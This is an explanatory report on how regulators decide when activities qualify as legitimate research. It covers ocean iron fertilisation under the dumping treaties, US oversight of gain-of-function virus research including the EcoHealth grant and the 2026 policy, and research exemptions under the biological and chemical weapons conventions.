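Iron is scarce in large parts of the open ocean, and adding a small amount can set off a plankton bloom visible from space. Some of the carbon that the plankton take up sinks when they die, and scientists want to find out how much of it stays down and for how long. Without waiting for an answer, the American company Planktos planned in 2007 to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron west of the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon offsets based on the bloom, while presenting the voyage as a pilot project. It told US officials that it might use a foreign-flagged ship, which would have put the release beyond American dumping law. The company ran out of money and dropped the plan in early 2008.

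Governments responded through the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, the two global treaties on dumping waste at sea. Both treaties leave a gap for anyone who puts material in the sea for a purpose "other than the mere disposal thereof", provided that this is not contrary to the treaties' aims. A company adding iron could say that it was not disposing of anything. In 2008 the parties resolved that they should not allow any ocean fertilisation except legitimate scientific research. Two years later they adopted a method for deciding what qualifies, known as the assessment framework, in IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2* (2010). (The IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, hosts the treaties.)

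A proposal has to meet four conditions before anyone looks at its environmental effects:

- It should be designed to answer questions that add to scientific knowledge. The proposal states its hypotheses, methods, scale, timing and location, and justifies why other methods could not reasonably produce the same results.
- Economic interests should not influence the design, conduct or outcomes, and there should be no "financial and/or economic gain arising directly from the experiment or its outcomes".
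- Scientists should review the proposal, and governments should take the review into account and publish it if the proposal succeeds.
- The researchers should commit themselves to publishing in peer-reviewed journals and to releasing their data by a stated date.

The condition on money combines two tests. The first is whether economic interests have "influenced" an experiment's design, which depends on motives and has all the difficulties of a purpose test. The second is whether anyone stands to gain directly, which can mostly be checked from contracts and accounts. The framework allows payment for services, so a shipowner can charge for the ship. It also allows "future financial impacts of patented technology", so a company may run an experiment in the hope of a profitable patent, but it may not sell the carbon that the experiment stores.

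The Convention on Biological Diversity, a separate treaty, had gone further in 2008. Its members agreed to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for research in coastal waters, according to Geoengineering Politics' *LC/LP Agrees on Ocean Fertilization Assessment Framework* (2010). The exception covers only small-scale studies, which can't be used to generate or sell carbon offsets. The coastal limit suited the science badly because coastal water usually gets plenty of iron from the land and the interesting experiments are far offshore. In January 2009 the German research ministry held up LOHAFEX, an Indian-German iron experiment whose ship was already at sea, until independent reviewers had cleared it. The dumping framework has no coastal limit and, according to IMO's *Assessment Framework*, no minimum size, so small experiments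 need assessment too.

### From proposal to permission

Under the framework, a government classifies the project, not the researcher. More than one government may have a claim to do so, since the ship's flag, the port where it loads the iron, the funders and the site can all belong to different countries. Those governments are supposed to agree on a lead, but a country whose own waters are involved automatically takes that role. This partly addresses the foreign-flag manoeuvre that Planktos had considered, because the countries of the port and the funders can still have a claim after the ship changes its flag.

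The lead government first checks that the activity is ocean fertilisation and that it meets the four conditions. A proposal that fails must be revised before it can go further. If the proposal passes, the government informs the treaties' secretariat and begins an environmental assessment. The researchers name their funders and any commercial interests, state how much material they will release and where, and predict the consequences in what the framework calls an impact hypothesis. They describe the site's currents, chemistry and wildlife, then work out where the material will go and what it could do there. Possible harms include toxic algal blooms, loss of oxygen in deep water, and "nutrient robbing", in which a bloom uses up nutrients that ecosystems downstream depend on. The assessment rates each harm by likelihood and size and sets out how the researchers will reduce it, monitor it, and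 stop if the prediction proves wrong.

The government may declare the project legitimate research only after all of this. It should also have consulted the people affected and sought consent from every country in the region of potential impact. The permission covers a fixed period and area, and the government publishes the documents when it decides. It can change or revoke the permission in response to later monitoring results. This exemption is more demanding than Article VIII of the whaling convention, although national governments still make the decision and the framework is only a resolution.

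### The release off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 a fishing boat released about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia. The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, which belonged to the village of Old Massett, organised the release, and Russ George, the founder of Planktos, directed it. The corporation hoped the iron would make plankton grow and so feed young salmon. It also intended to sell carbon credits, and the village had lent it about 2.5 million Canadian dollars, expecting the credits to repay the loan.

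A proposal of this kind would have failed at the initial assessment, because income from carbon credits is a direct financial gain from the experiment. An official could have seen this from the terms of the loan alone, without judging whether George was a sincere scientist. The proposal might have had a chance on scientific design, since the crew took measurements of the bloom and the corporation called the project research. Feeding salmon would not have exempted it from the rules. The framework exempts conventional fish farming but covers any activity whose principal intention is to stimulate plankton growth, which was how the project was meant to feed the fish.

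But no official made that assessment, because the corporation did not put the project through the framework. The public learned of it from newspapers three months after the iron went into the water. The treaties' members expressed "grave concern" at their meeting that autumn, and Canadian investigators searched the corporation's offices in March 2013. The corporation maintained that it had broken no law. Under the money rule, the project was clearly an abuse, but the rule did not prevent it because a condition on applications does not affect those who never apply.

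### An amendment still waiting for members

In October 2013 the Protocol's parties adopted an amendment that would make the arrangement binding. The *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (Centre for International Law, 2013) creates a list of regulated techniques. Ocean fertilisation is the only entry so far, and governments may permit it only as legitimate scientific research. The amendment repeats the condition on financial gain and adds that, before they start, researchers must have the money for the whole programme, including any monitoring and mitigation the permit requires. Funders must therefore pay for the experiment in advance and get no direct return on it, so in practice they are governments, universities and philanthropists.

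The amendment is not in force. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept it, and as of February 2026, *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* in the Dutch government's treaty database listed nine that had, from the United Kingdom in 2016 to Croatia in May 2025. Canada is not among them. IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP* counts 44 parties, which would put the threshold at 30, and more countries have joined the Protocol since that count. Until the amendment takes effect, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply.

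Members have meanwhile considered newer techniques, such as dissolving alkaline minerals in seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. In 2023 they stated that such activities, "other than legitimate scientific research, should be deferred", according to IMO's *LC 45/LP 18* (2023). A draft resolution the next year would have added some of these techniques to the amendment's list. Ocean Visions, an American organisation that supports ocean carbon removal, urged governments not to act on the draft and warned of direct harm to work in the field in its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024). The list did not change. In 2025 the parties noted the growing number of activities at sea, including those of private companies, and set up a group to report in October 2026, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*.

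One of the group's tasks was to find a common interpretation of the ban on financial gain. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, issued at the 2025 meeting, shows that the parties had still not agreed on what the clause means, fifteen years after they first adopted it. For example, it is unclear whether the word "directly" exempts a start-up that sells no credits from its trial but uses the results to raise money from investors, or one that takes payment now for carbon it promises to remove in five years.

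### What a money rule screens out and what it costs

The two histories suggest that a ban on direct gain works well against people whose business is the exempt activity. Neither Planktos's project nor the Haida corporation's made financial sense without selling carbon credits. If Dutch crews had been unable to sell research-caught sole, few owners would have wanted the extra licences. The comparison is loose, though, because the Netherlands had a fleet ready to convert and a government eager to help, whereas nobody has yet built an industry on iron fertilisation. A ban on sales would also miss other kinds of gain. A company can profit later from patents, know-how or an early lead over its competitors, and a government can use research to keep an industry alive at public expense.

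The money rule hinders research that nobody will fund in advance. Scientists carried out thirteen iron fertilisation experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009 and none in the following decade. The rule can hardly be the main reason, because those thirteen were not selling anything, and public controversy and disappointing results had made funders wary. Academic work can still fit the rule. *International Governance of Ocean Iron Fertilization Research* applies the framework to field trials proposed by Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, a research consortium, to show regulators how they might use it. The rule could affect newer techniques more, because some of the companies testing them pay for trials by selling carbon credits. The treaties' scientific advisers say that large gaps in knowledge remain, and banning that income would probably leave some of those gaps unfilled for longer.

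Pulse fishing is the clearer example of the drawbacks of banning sales. Ten years of data from working boats would have cost far more if the crews had had to throw the fish away, and wasting saleable sole would have benefited nobody. A ban on sales therefore makes most sense where the activity could do serious harm and a small experiment can answer the question without income. Where research needs ordinary commercial operation, it seems better to allow sales and have an independent body set the number of boats. Lawmakers can also let researchers recover their costs but keep no profit, as US rules on experimental drugs do, although someone then has to audit the costs.

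## Who classifies the work: risky virus research in the United States

Virus research is harder to police than fishing or lending, where an inspector can count boats or read the terms of a loan. The rules for virus research depend on what an experiment is likely to produce, and somebody has to predict that before it starts. Since 2014 the US government has put extra checks, and now a funding ban, on experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Its policies have differed mainly in who makes the prediction and who can overrule it.

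### Why the rules depend on a prediction

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The term covers a lot of ordinary biology, but the political argument is about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. That argument intensified in 2011 over two projects in which scientists had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Both were funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), H5N1 had an estimated fatality rate of about 60 per cent in people, who had caught it from birds rather than from each other.

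Supporters of such work argue that viruses mutate anyway, and that experiments show which mutations to watch for and help vaccine makers prepare. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and think safer methods could answer many of the same questions. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found broad agreement that the research carries risks and has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

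Officials decide whether an experiment needs special review by its expected outcome, because by the time there are results, the virus already exists. Reviewing every project that touches a dangerous virus would not be sensible either, since that would include a lot of routine testing. The scientist who wrote the proposal usually knows most about what the experiment is likely to do, but also has the most to lose from a worrying forecast, since special review takes time and may end in refusal. Even someone doing genuine research therefore has a reason to read the definition of risky work narrowly. Honest forecasts can also be wrong, because an experiment can strengthen a virus even if nobody designed it to.

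### The 2014 pause

In the summer of 2014, staff at a federal laboratory sent colleagues live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and researchers at another agency found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. Neither lapse involved gain-of-function work, but they made officials less confident that laboratories could contain it. That October the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for certain work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air.

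The pause did not apply to testing viruses as they occur in nature, which laboratories have to do to track each year's flu. But this exception did not cover tests that were "reasonably anticipated" to strengthen the virus, so it depended on the same prediction. The announcement did not specify how likely an outcome had to be to count as reasonably anticipated. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project as urgently necessary for public health or national security.

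NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. It wrote to the scientists in charge and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their own work (U.S. government, 2014). NIH then discussed the details with them, and the funding agency decided unclear cases. NIH later exempted seven of the 18. The number of projects covered by the pause changed during these discussions, and GAO later counted 21.

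This process mixed self-classification with outside judgement. NIH provided a check by choosing which projects to question, but it relied on the scientists for the experimental details. The pause stopped work under government contracts, but the government only had to ask scientists who already held grants to stop voluntarily. Officials expected to replace the pause within a year, but it lasted until December 2017.

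### How a project could miss review after 2017

The replacement came from NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It is usually called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A departmental group of experts from several fields would weigh a project's risks and benefits and ask whether a safer method could answer the same question. However, the group saw only the projects that a funding agency referred to it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes a process with several points at which a project could drop out:

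1. The framework covered only proposals seeking HHS money. Companies that paid for their own experiments never entered the process. Other departments could have set up similar reviews, but the Congressional Research Service found that none had done so.
2. The framework excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and work to develop or produce vaccines. It also excluded viruses recovered from nature, however dangerous.
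3. The enhanced virus had to be both likely "highly transmissible" and likely "highly virulent". If officials expected only moderate virulence, the project fell outside.
4. Staff at the funding agency had to judge whether the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a virus. HHS had set no standard for the phrase, so two officials could read the same proposal differently.
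5. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, staff sent doubtful cases to an internal committee. This committee decided whether the department needed to see them.

Projects that got through all five stages reached the departmental group, whose advice did not bind the agency. NIAID's written procedure told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a proposal to the committee. But if staff decided not to send one, the departmental group never got the chance to disagree.

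The group reviewed four projects in about seven years. According to *Research Reviews*, published by ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the process, the group found two bird flu projects acceptable with changes. It found the risky parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. GAO's account of the 2019 project differs, though in both accounts NIH did not fund the risky part. GAO reports that the group accepted the project with extra safeguards and that NIH then funded a revised version without the enhanced viruses.

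It is hard to say whether four is too few. The policy may concern only "a small amount of research proposals", as an NIH official quoted by WFDD (2023) said, but the count would also be low if staff were classifying too many projects as safe. To find out which, someone independent would have to examine a sample of the proposals that NIAID had not referred, and P3CO made no provision for that.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

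One project that was not referred for review has had more scrutiny than all four that were reviewed. EcoHealth Alliance ran it, a New York non-profit that studies how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014 NIAID gave EcoHealth a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect humans, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Part of the work involved combining pieces of different coronaviruses into chimeric viruses and testing whether they could infect human cells.

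The HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, later reconstructed the decisions in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). On 28 May 2016 NIAID staff told EcoHealth that, judging by its latest progress report, the pause might apply to its research. They asked for more information, including evidence either way. EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the chimeric viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also offered to stop experiments with any virus that grew much better than specified benchmarks and to tell NIAID if this happened.

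NIAID accepted this on 7 July. It concluded that the chimeric viruses were "not reasonably anticipated" to be more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air, and made EcoHealth's offer a condition of the grant. It looked at the project again in 2018, after P3CO had replaced the pause, and again decided the department did not need to review it. The new terms required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as well as the natural strain. NIAID warned that the department might then have to review further work.

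EcoHealth's report on the following year's experiments was due in September 2019. NIH did not ask for it until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it that August. After reading it, NIH officials concluded that one experiment had exceeded the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the report was late and rejected the claim of enhanced growth. It also said it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report, but NIH could not establish whether the two experiments were the same. The inspector general agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it.

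People who think NIAID misclassified the project argue that the pause should have covered it and that the department should have reviewed it after 2017. They can point out that the scientists were making new combinations of viruses from a family that had already caused one deadly epidemic, and that NIAID thought enhanced growth plausible enough to write a condition about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, NIAID's defenders reply that the original bat virus could already infect human cells, so a modified virus that could also infect them had not become more transmissible.

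The later growth result does not settle whether NIAID's reading was right, because faster growth in an experiment is not the same as easier spread through the air, and a forecast should be judged by what people knew when they made it. A careful official might also attach a stop condition to a risk that seemed small. But nobody can show that NIAID's reading was right, because "reasonably anticipated" had no agreed meaning. The inspector general did not try to answer the scientific question, saying it was beyond the audit's scope and expertise.

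The procedure is easier to criticise than the conclusion. NIAID asked the grant holder whether the work was risky, adopted the safeguard the grant holder suggested, and then lost track of the report that would have shown whether the safeguard had been triggered. Referring the project to the department would have taken some time and provided a second opinion from people who had not funded the work.

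NIAID handled a later EcoHealth grant in much the same way. On 30 April 2020 staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens in the application. They questioned EcoHealth the next day, got an answer on 5 May and decided by 7 May that the work did not qualify, without referring it to NIAID's own committee. For a third grant, NIAID told the auditors that it had found the application outside the framework but gave them no further record of considering a referral. The inspector general recommended that NIH assess whether staff were in fact erring on the side of inclusion.

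Much of the public interest in the first grant concerns how the COVID-19 pandemic began, which is a separate question from how NIAID classified the work. In December 2024 the majority on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident. The minority wrote in its report that such an accident and a natural origin both remained plausible. NIH told the inspector general it did not believe either disputed experiment was associated with the pandemic.

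### Advice in 2023 and a new policy in 2024

In January 2023, GAO recommended that HHS write down what "reasonably anticipated" means. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation and had not carried it out by December 2025.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, went further the same month and proposed dropping the blanket exclusions for vaccine and surveillance work. The exclusions sorted projects by purpose, but coming from a vaccine project doesn't make an altered virus any safer. Under the proposal, most such projects would still avoid special review, but only after someone had looked at what the experiments might produce.

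The board also thought the definition was too strict. It warned that an emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could lead officials to overlook some risky research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. COVID-19, for example, kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it devastated the world, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) noted in their report on an earlier draft.

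The White House adopted part of this advice in May 2024. Its new policy covered enhanced pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe disease", regardless of which virus the scientists had started from. Including any starting virus matters in a case like EcoHealth's, where people could argue that the original virus was not known to be dangerous to humans. Research institutions, funding agencies and their parent departments would all help review the riskiest category. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the previous year. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who has warned against obstructing useful research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" that the policy would not have a chilling effect.

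The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, in an executive order, President Trump told officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In June NIH ordered its grant holders to search their own projects for work that met the order's definition. They had until the end of the month, less than two weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

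The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also halted some antibody research not directly connected with pathogens. The microbiologists' society ASM (2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that the suspensions included work "long recognized as essential to public health".

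### The 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and was released eight days later. It names seven outcomes rather than listing pathogens. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, widening its range of hosts, and making it resistant to drugs. An experiment is "dangerous" if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these and could do serious harm to society. Federal agencies may not fund such work. If an experiment "could potentially" have such a result, an agency may fund it only after an independent review meant to ensure that it does not fall into the banned category.

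The policy gives several people a part in the classification:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Scientist in charge | Classify the project before applying and attest to the result in writing; keep reassessing it; if it may have become banned work, stop and notify the agency within 24 hours |
| Institution | Certify applications and attest that the scientist classified each project correctly; set up a panel of at least five experts, free of conflicts of interest, to assess risky projects with the scientist |
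| Funding agency | Check the attestations on proposals it may fund, and look for risky work that scientists and institutions missed |
| Independent review body | Review potentially dangerous projects, within 90 days where practicable, and advise the agency; audit some of the projects that scientists classified as safe |
| White House science office | Review the policy at least every four years |

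Some of these provisions fix faults that the EcoHealth case exposed. The policy replaces "immediately" with a 24-hour deadline. It also nearly provides the definition GAO had asked for. Research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists can use this test to decide when to send a project for review. However, the ban depends on "substantial risk", which the policy does not define.

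A single body will now review risky projects for every federal agency. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run it, to protect its independence. The body still only makes recommendations, and it reviews only projects that somebody has flagged. If the scientist, the institution and the agency all think a project is safe, as EcoHealth and NIAID did, it goes ahead without outside review.

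The random audit is meant to catch mistakes of this kind. Each year the review body may examine up to 25 per cent of the "negative attestations", the signed statements that a project does not meet the definition. P3CO had no such check, and the audits could show for the first time how often scientists and agencies misclassify risky work. But the policy sets no minimum, so a year with no audits would comply. Since everyone who applies for federal life-science funding must make an attestation, auditing a quarter of them would probably mean reading thousands of proposals. Tax audits provide better evidence on how far a given rate of checking deters false statements.

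A false attestation can be expensive. Funding recipients must accept that complying with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Accepting it makes it harder for a recipient to argue later that a false statement was unimportant. An institution or scientist that breaks the rules may also lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, so universities have a strong reason to check what their staff sign.

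The funding penalties can also apply to people who did not lie, because they cover a "failure to recognize and report" dangerous results that nobody anticipated. This discourages wilful blindness, but it may also lead anxious scientists to flag harmless projects, which would delay those projects and leave the review body less time for the serious ones.

The four-year review is weaker than an expiry date, because the policy continues unchanged if nobody acts on the review. This is probably better for a safety rule, since an expiry date would let the controls lapse if nobody renewed them.

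### Private money and computer models

The funding ban cannot stop people who do not want federal money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must also look for risky projects funded by others and report them once a year, but the policy does not forbid them. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls, although not doing so may count against it if it later applies for funding. Other laws still restrict who may hold certain listed pathogens. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and it leaves the options to a working group.

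Purely computational research is also outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government has listed as a concern. This includes developing software and using it to design new forms of pathogen. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. The 2014 pause drew a similar line, which is sensible for preventing accidents because a computer model cannot infect anybody. It does less to control transfers of designs, since a federally funded team could design an agent without breaking the ban and a privately funded laboratory could then make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

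### Do the definitions stop useful work?

Many scientists think the policy covers too much. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad and the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous, and warned that shutting down the research those definitions cover would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Gronvall, who had been hopeful in 2024, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that she thought the new policy was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive.

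In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The EcoHealth grant is at least a partial answer, since nobody outside NIAID reviewed its classification until after the experiments were over. But it does not justify such broad definitions, because a single outside body could have reviewed that project under a much narrower rule.

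In reply, HHS said that the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests under strong safeguards. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that the strictest scrutiny is for work that could create extraordinary risks. These statements describe officials' intentions, but scientists have to sign attestations about what the policy's text covers. For example, drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes, but it is also an ordinary subject of tuberculosis research. A tuberculosis study of drug resistance is exempt from the ban only if its results could not cause "significant negative societal consequences", and the policy's examples of these range from overwhelmed hospitals to lost trade and tourism.

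The funding agencies had 120 days to issue guidance, which could narrow the definitions considerably. Scientists who lost funding in 2025 will have their projects suspended until the agencies finish both the guidance and the arrangements for review, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

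## Quantity limits and inspections: research under the weapons treaties

The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons depend on what a country makes or keeps, how much of it, and why, whereas the American rules for virus research depend on what an experiment might produce. Both have to leave room for research, because a vaccine maker needs the pathogen and an army needs to test its gas masks. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets each government judge what amount is reasonable, and it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies much the same test but adds limits in grams, kilograms and tonnes, and an agency to check them.

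### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the biological treaty forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins unless the types and quantities are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, does not list banned germs. A company may keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but a government that grows any amount of them for a bomb breaks the treaty.

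The type and quantity of a pathogen that a laboratory holds are evidence of its purpose. If the laboratory says it is testing a vaccine, an outsider can ask whether the test needs that strain and that much of it. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the number of whales Japan killed for research. But the Biological Weapons Convention gives no figures, and Article I does not mention research. The earliest activity it bans is development, so governments can disagree about when studying a pathogen becomes developing a weapon.

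The wording has continued to apply as biology has advanced. The criterion covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that in 1980 the treaty's members confirmed that it applied to weapons made with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genes from different organisms.

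A second clause of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, with no allowance for small quantities.

The treaty has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, and each member decides how to classify its own work. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States and three other countries each have a veto.

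### The Soviet programme behind civilian institutes

The Soviet Union was already breaking the convention when it signed in April 1972, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). It had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s and was starting a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. A top-secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave outsiders an innocent explanation for new institutes and factories.

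According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Biopreparat was founded in 1973 and 1974, mainly to hide weapons work behind nominally civilian enterprises. It had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defence also ran its own facilities, and at least nine sites in the combined system could each produce hundreds of tons of agent.

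Under the general purpose criterion, these facts clearly show a violation, since no vaccine programme needs hundreds of tons of pathogen, but nobody outside knew them at the time. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Davis recalls that a senior British official still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous" that year. Outsiders' understanding changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme publicly in 1992. Russian officials have since gone back to calling it defensive. The military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

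Soviet officials also suspected the Americans of using research as a cover. President Nixon had ended the US weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet scientists had to attend security briefings where they heard that it continued. In one version, the work had moved to universities and private companies. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States had added to the suspicion with a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret programme.

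Inspections might not have persuaded everyone. Zilinskas thinks that senior Soviet intelligence officials knew the American programme had ended, and some people in Moscow had their own reasons to want a new Soviet one. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who did much to win approval for it, wanted money for Soviet genetics. He supposedly remarked that the party leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. If it is roughly right, Soviet biologists sought funding by presenting their research to the government as weapons work, while the government told everyone else that its weapons programme was scientific research.

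### The American biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001 Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed secret American research that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, describes three projects:

- The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed biological bomb, after it had tried and failed to buy one. Officials said the model had no fuse and could not work as a weapon.
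- The Defense Department built a small production plant in Nevada from parts anyone could buy, reportedly to show how easily others could do the same. The plant made only harmless substitutes for real agents.
- The department planned to make a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, so that it could test the American vaccine against it. It had asked Russia for a sample and not received one. Work had not begun.

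RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research and called it purely defensive. Officials said that government lawyers had reviewed the projects and that Congress had been told. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

A quantity test helps with only one of these projects. Testing a vaccine takes a small amount of anthrax, so a large batch would have been suspicious. The Nevada plant held no dangerous agent to measure, and people worried about its equipment. The bomb is the hardest to defend, because the clause on delivery devices does not exempt protective work. The government could reply that a model without a fuse was not designed for hostile use, but legality would then depend on intent again.

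A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate defence. The official also thought Washington would have been the first to object if another country had done this. That seems right, and it is a drawback of letting each government's lawyers apply the test in private. Even if all three projects were lawful, other governments had learned of them from a newspaper.

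### Why the verification talks failed

Members had been negotiating a binding protocol since the mid-1990s. The draft would have made countries declare important biological facilities, including some used for biodefence, and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, a few weeks before the disclosures. The talks required consensus, so its refusal ended them.

American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence secrets and the confidential work of drug companies. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, said in September that it "would make it very hard to do biodefense". She denied that the wish to keep the projects secret had anything to do with the decision.

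The first half of the argument is partly right, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Inspectors could visit a factory that made weapons and find nothing conclusive. But Biopreparat would have needed to disguise dozens of sites where most of the work was not civilian, and make sure thousands of employees gave the same false account. Visits would have made the program harder to hide, even if they had never produced proof.

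The subject then stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. It too works by consensus. After its session in August 2026, officials calculated that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December, gave them five working days to agree on the rest. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that governments need not stand by any agreed paragraph if they fail to agree on the whole report.

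Even successful talks would not create an inspectorate. Delegates agree that the treaty's review conference in 2027 should set up another group to discuss verification, but they have argued over whether that group should consider only legally binding measures and over what it should try to verify. In February the United States wanted to concentrate on the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many others wanted a wider scope. Export controls are another obstacle. Some governments mainly want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

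### The chemical treaty's numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty adds three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that need closer control. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, including nerve agents, which have little or no use outside weapons.

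A country may make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work means defence against chemical weapons, such as testing masks and detectors. The country's total stock for these purposes may never exceed one tonne, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within those limits, the rules depend on where the work happens.

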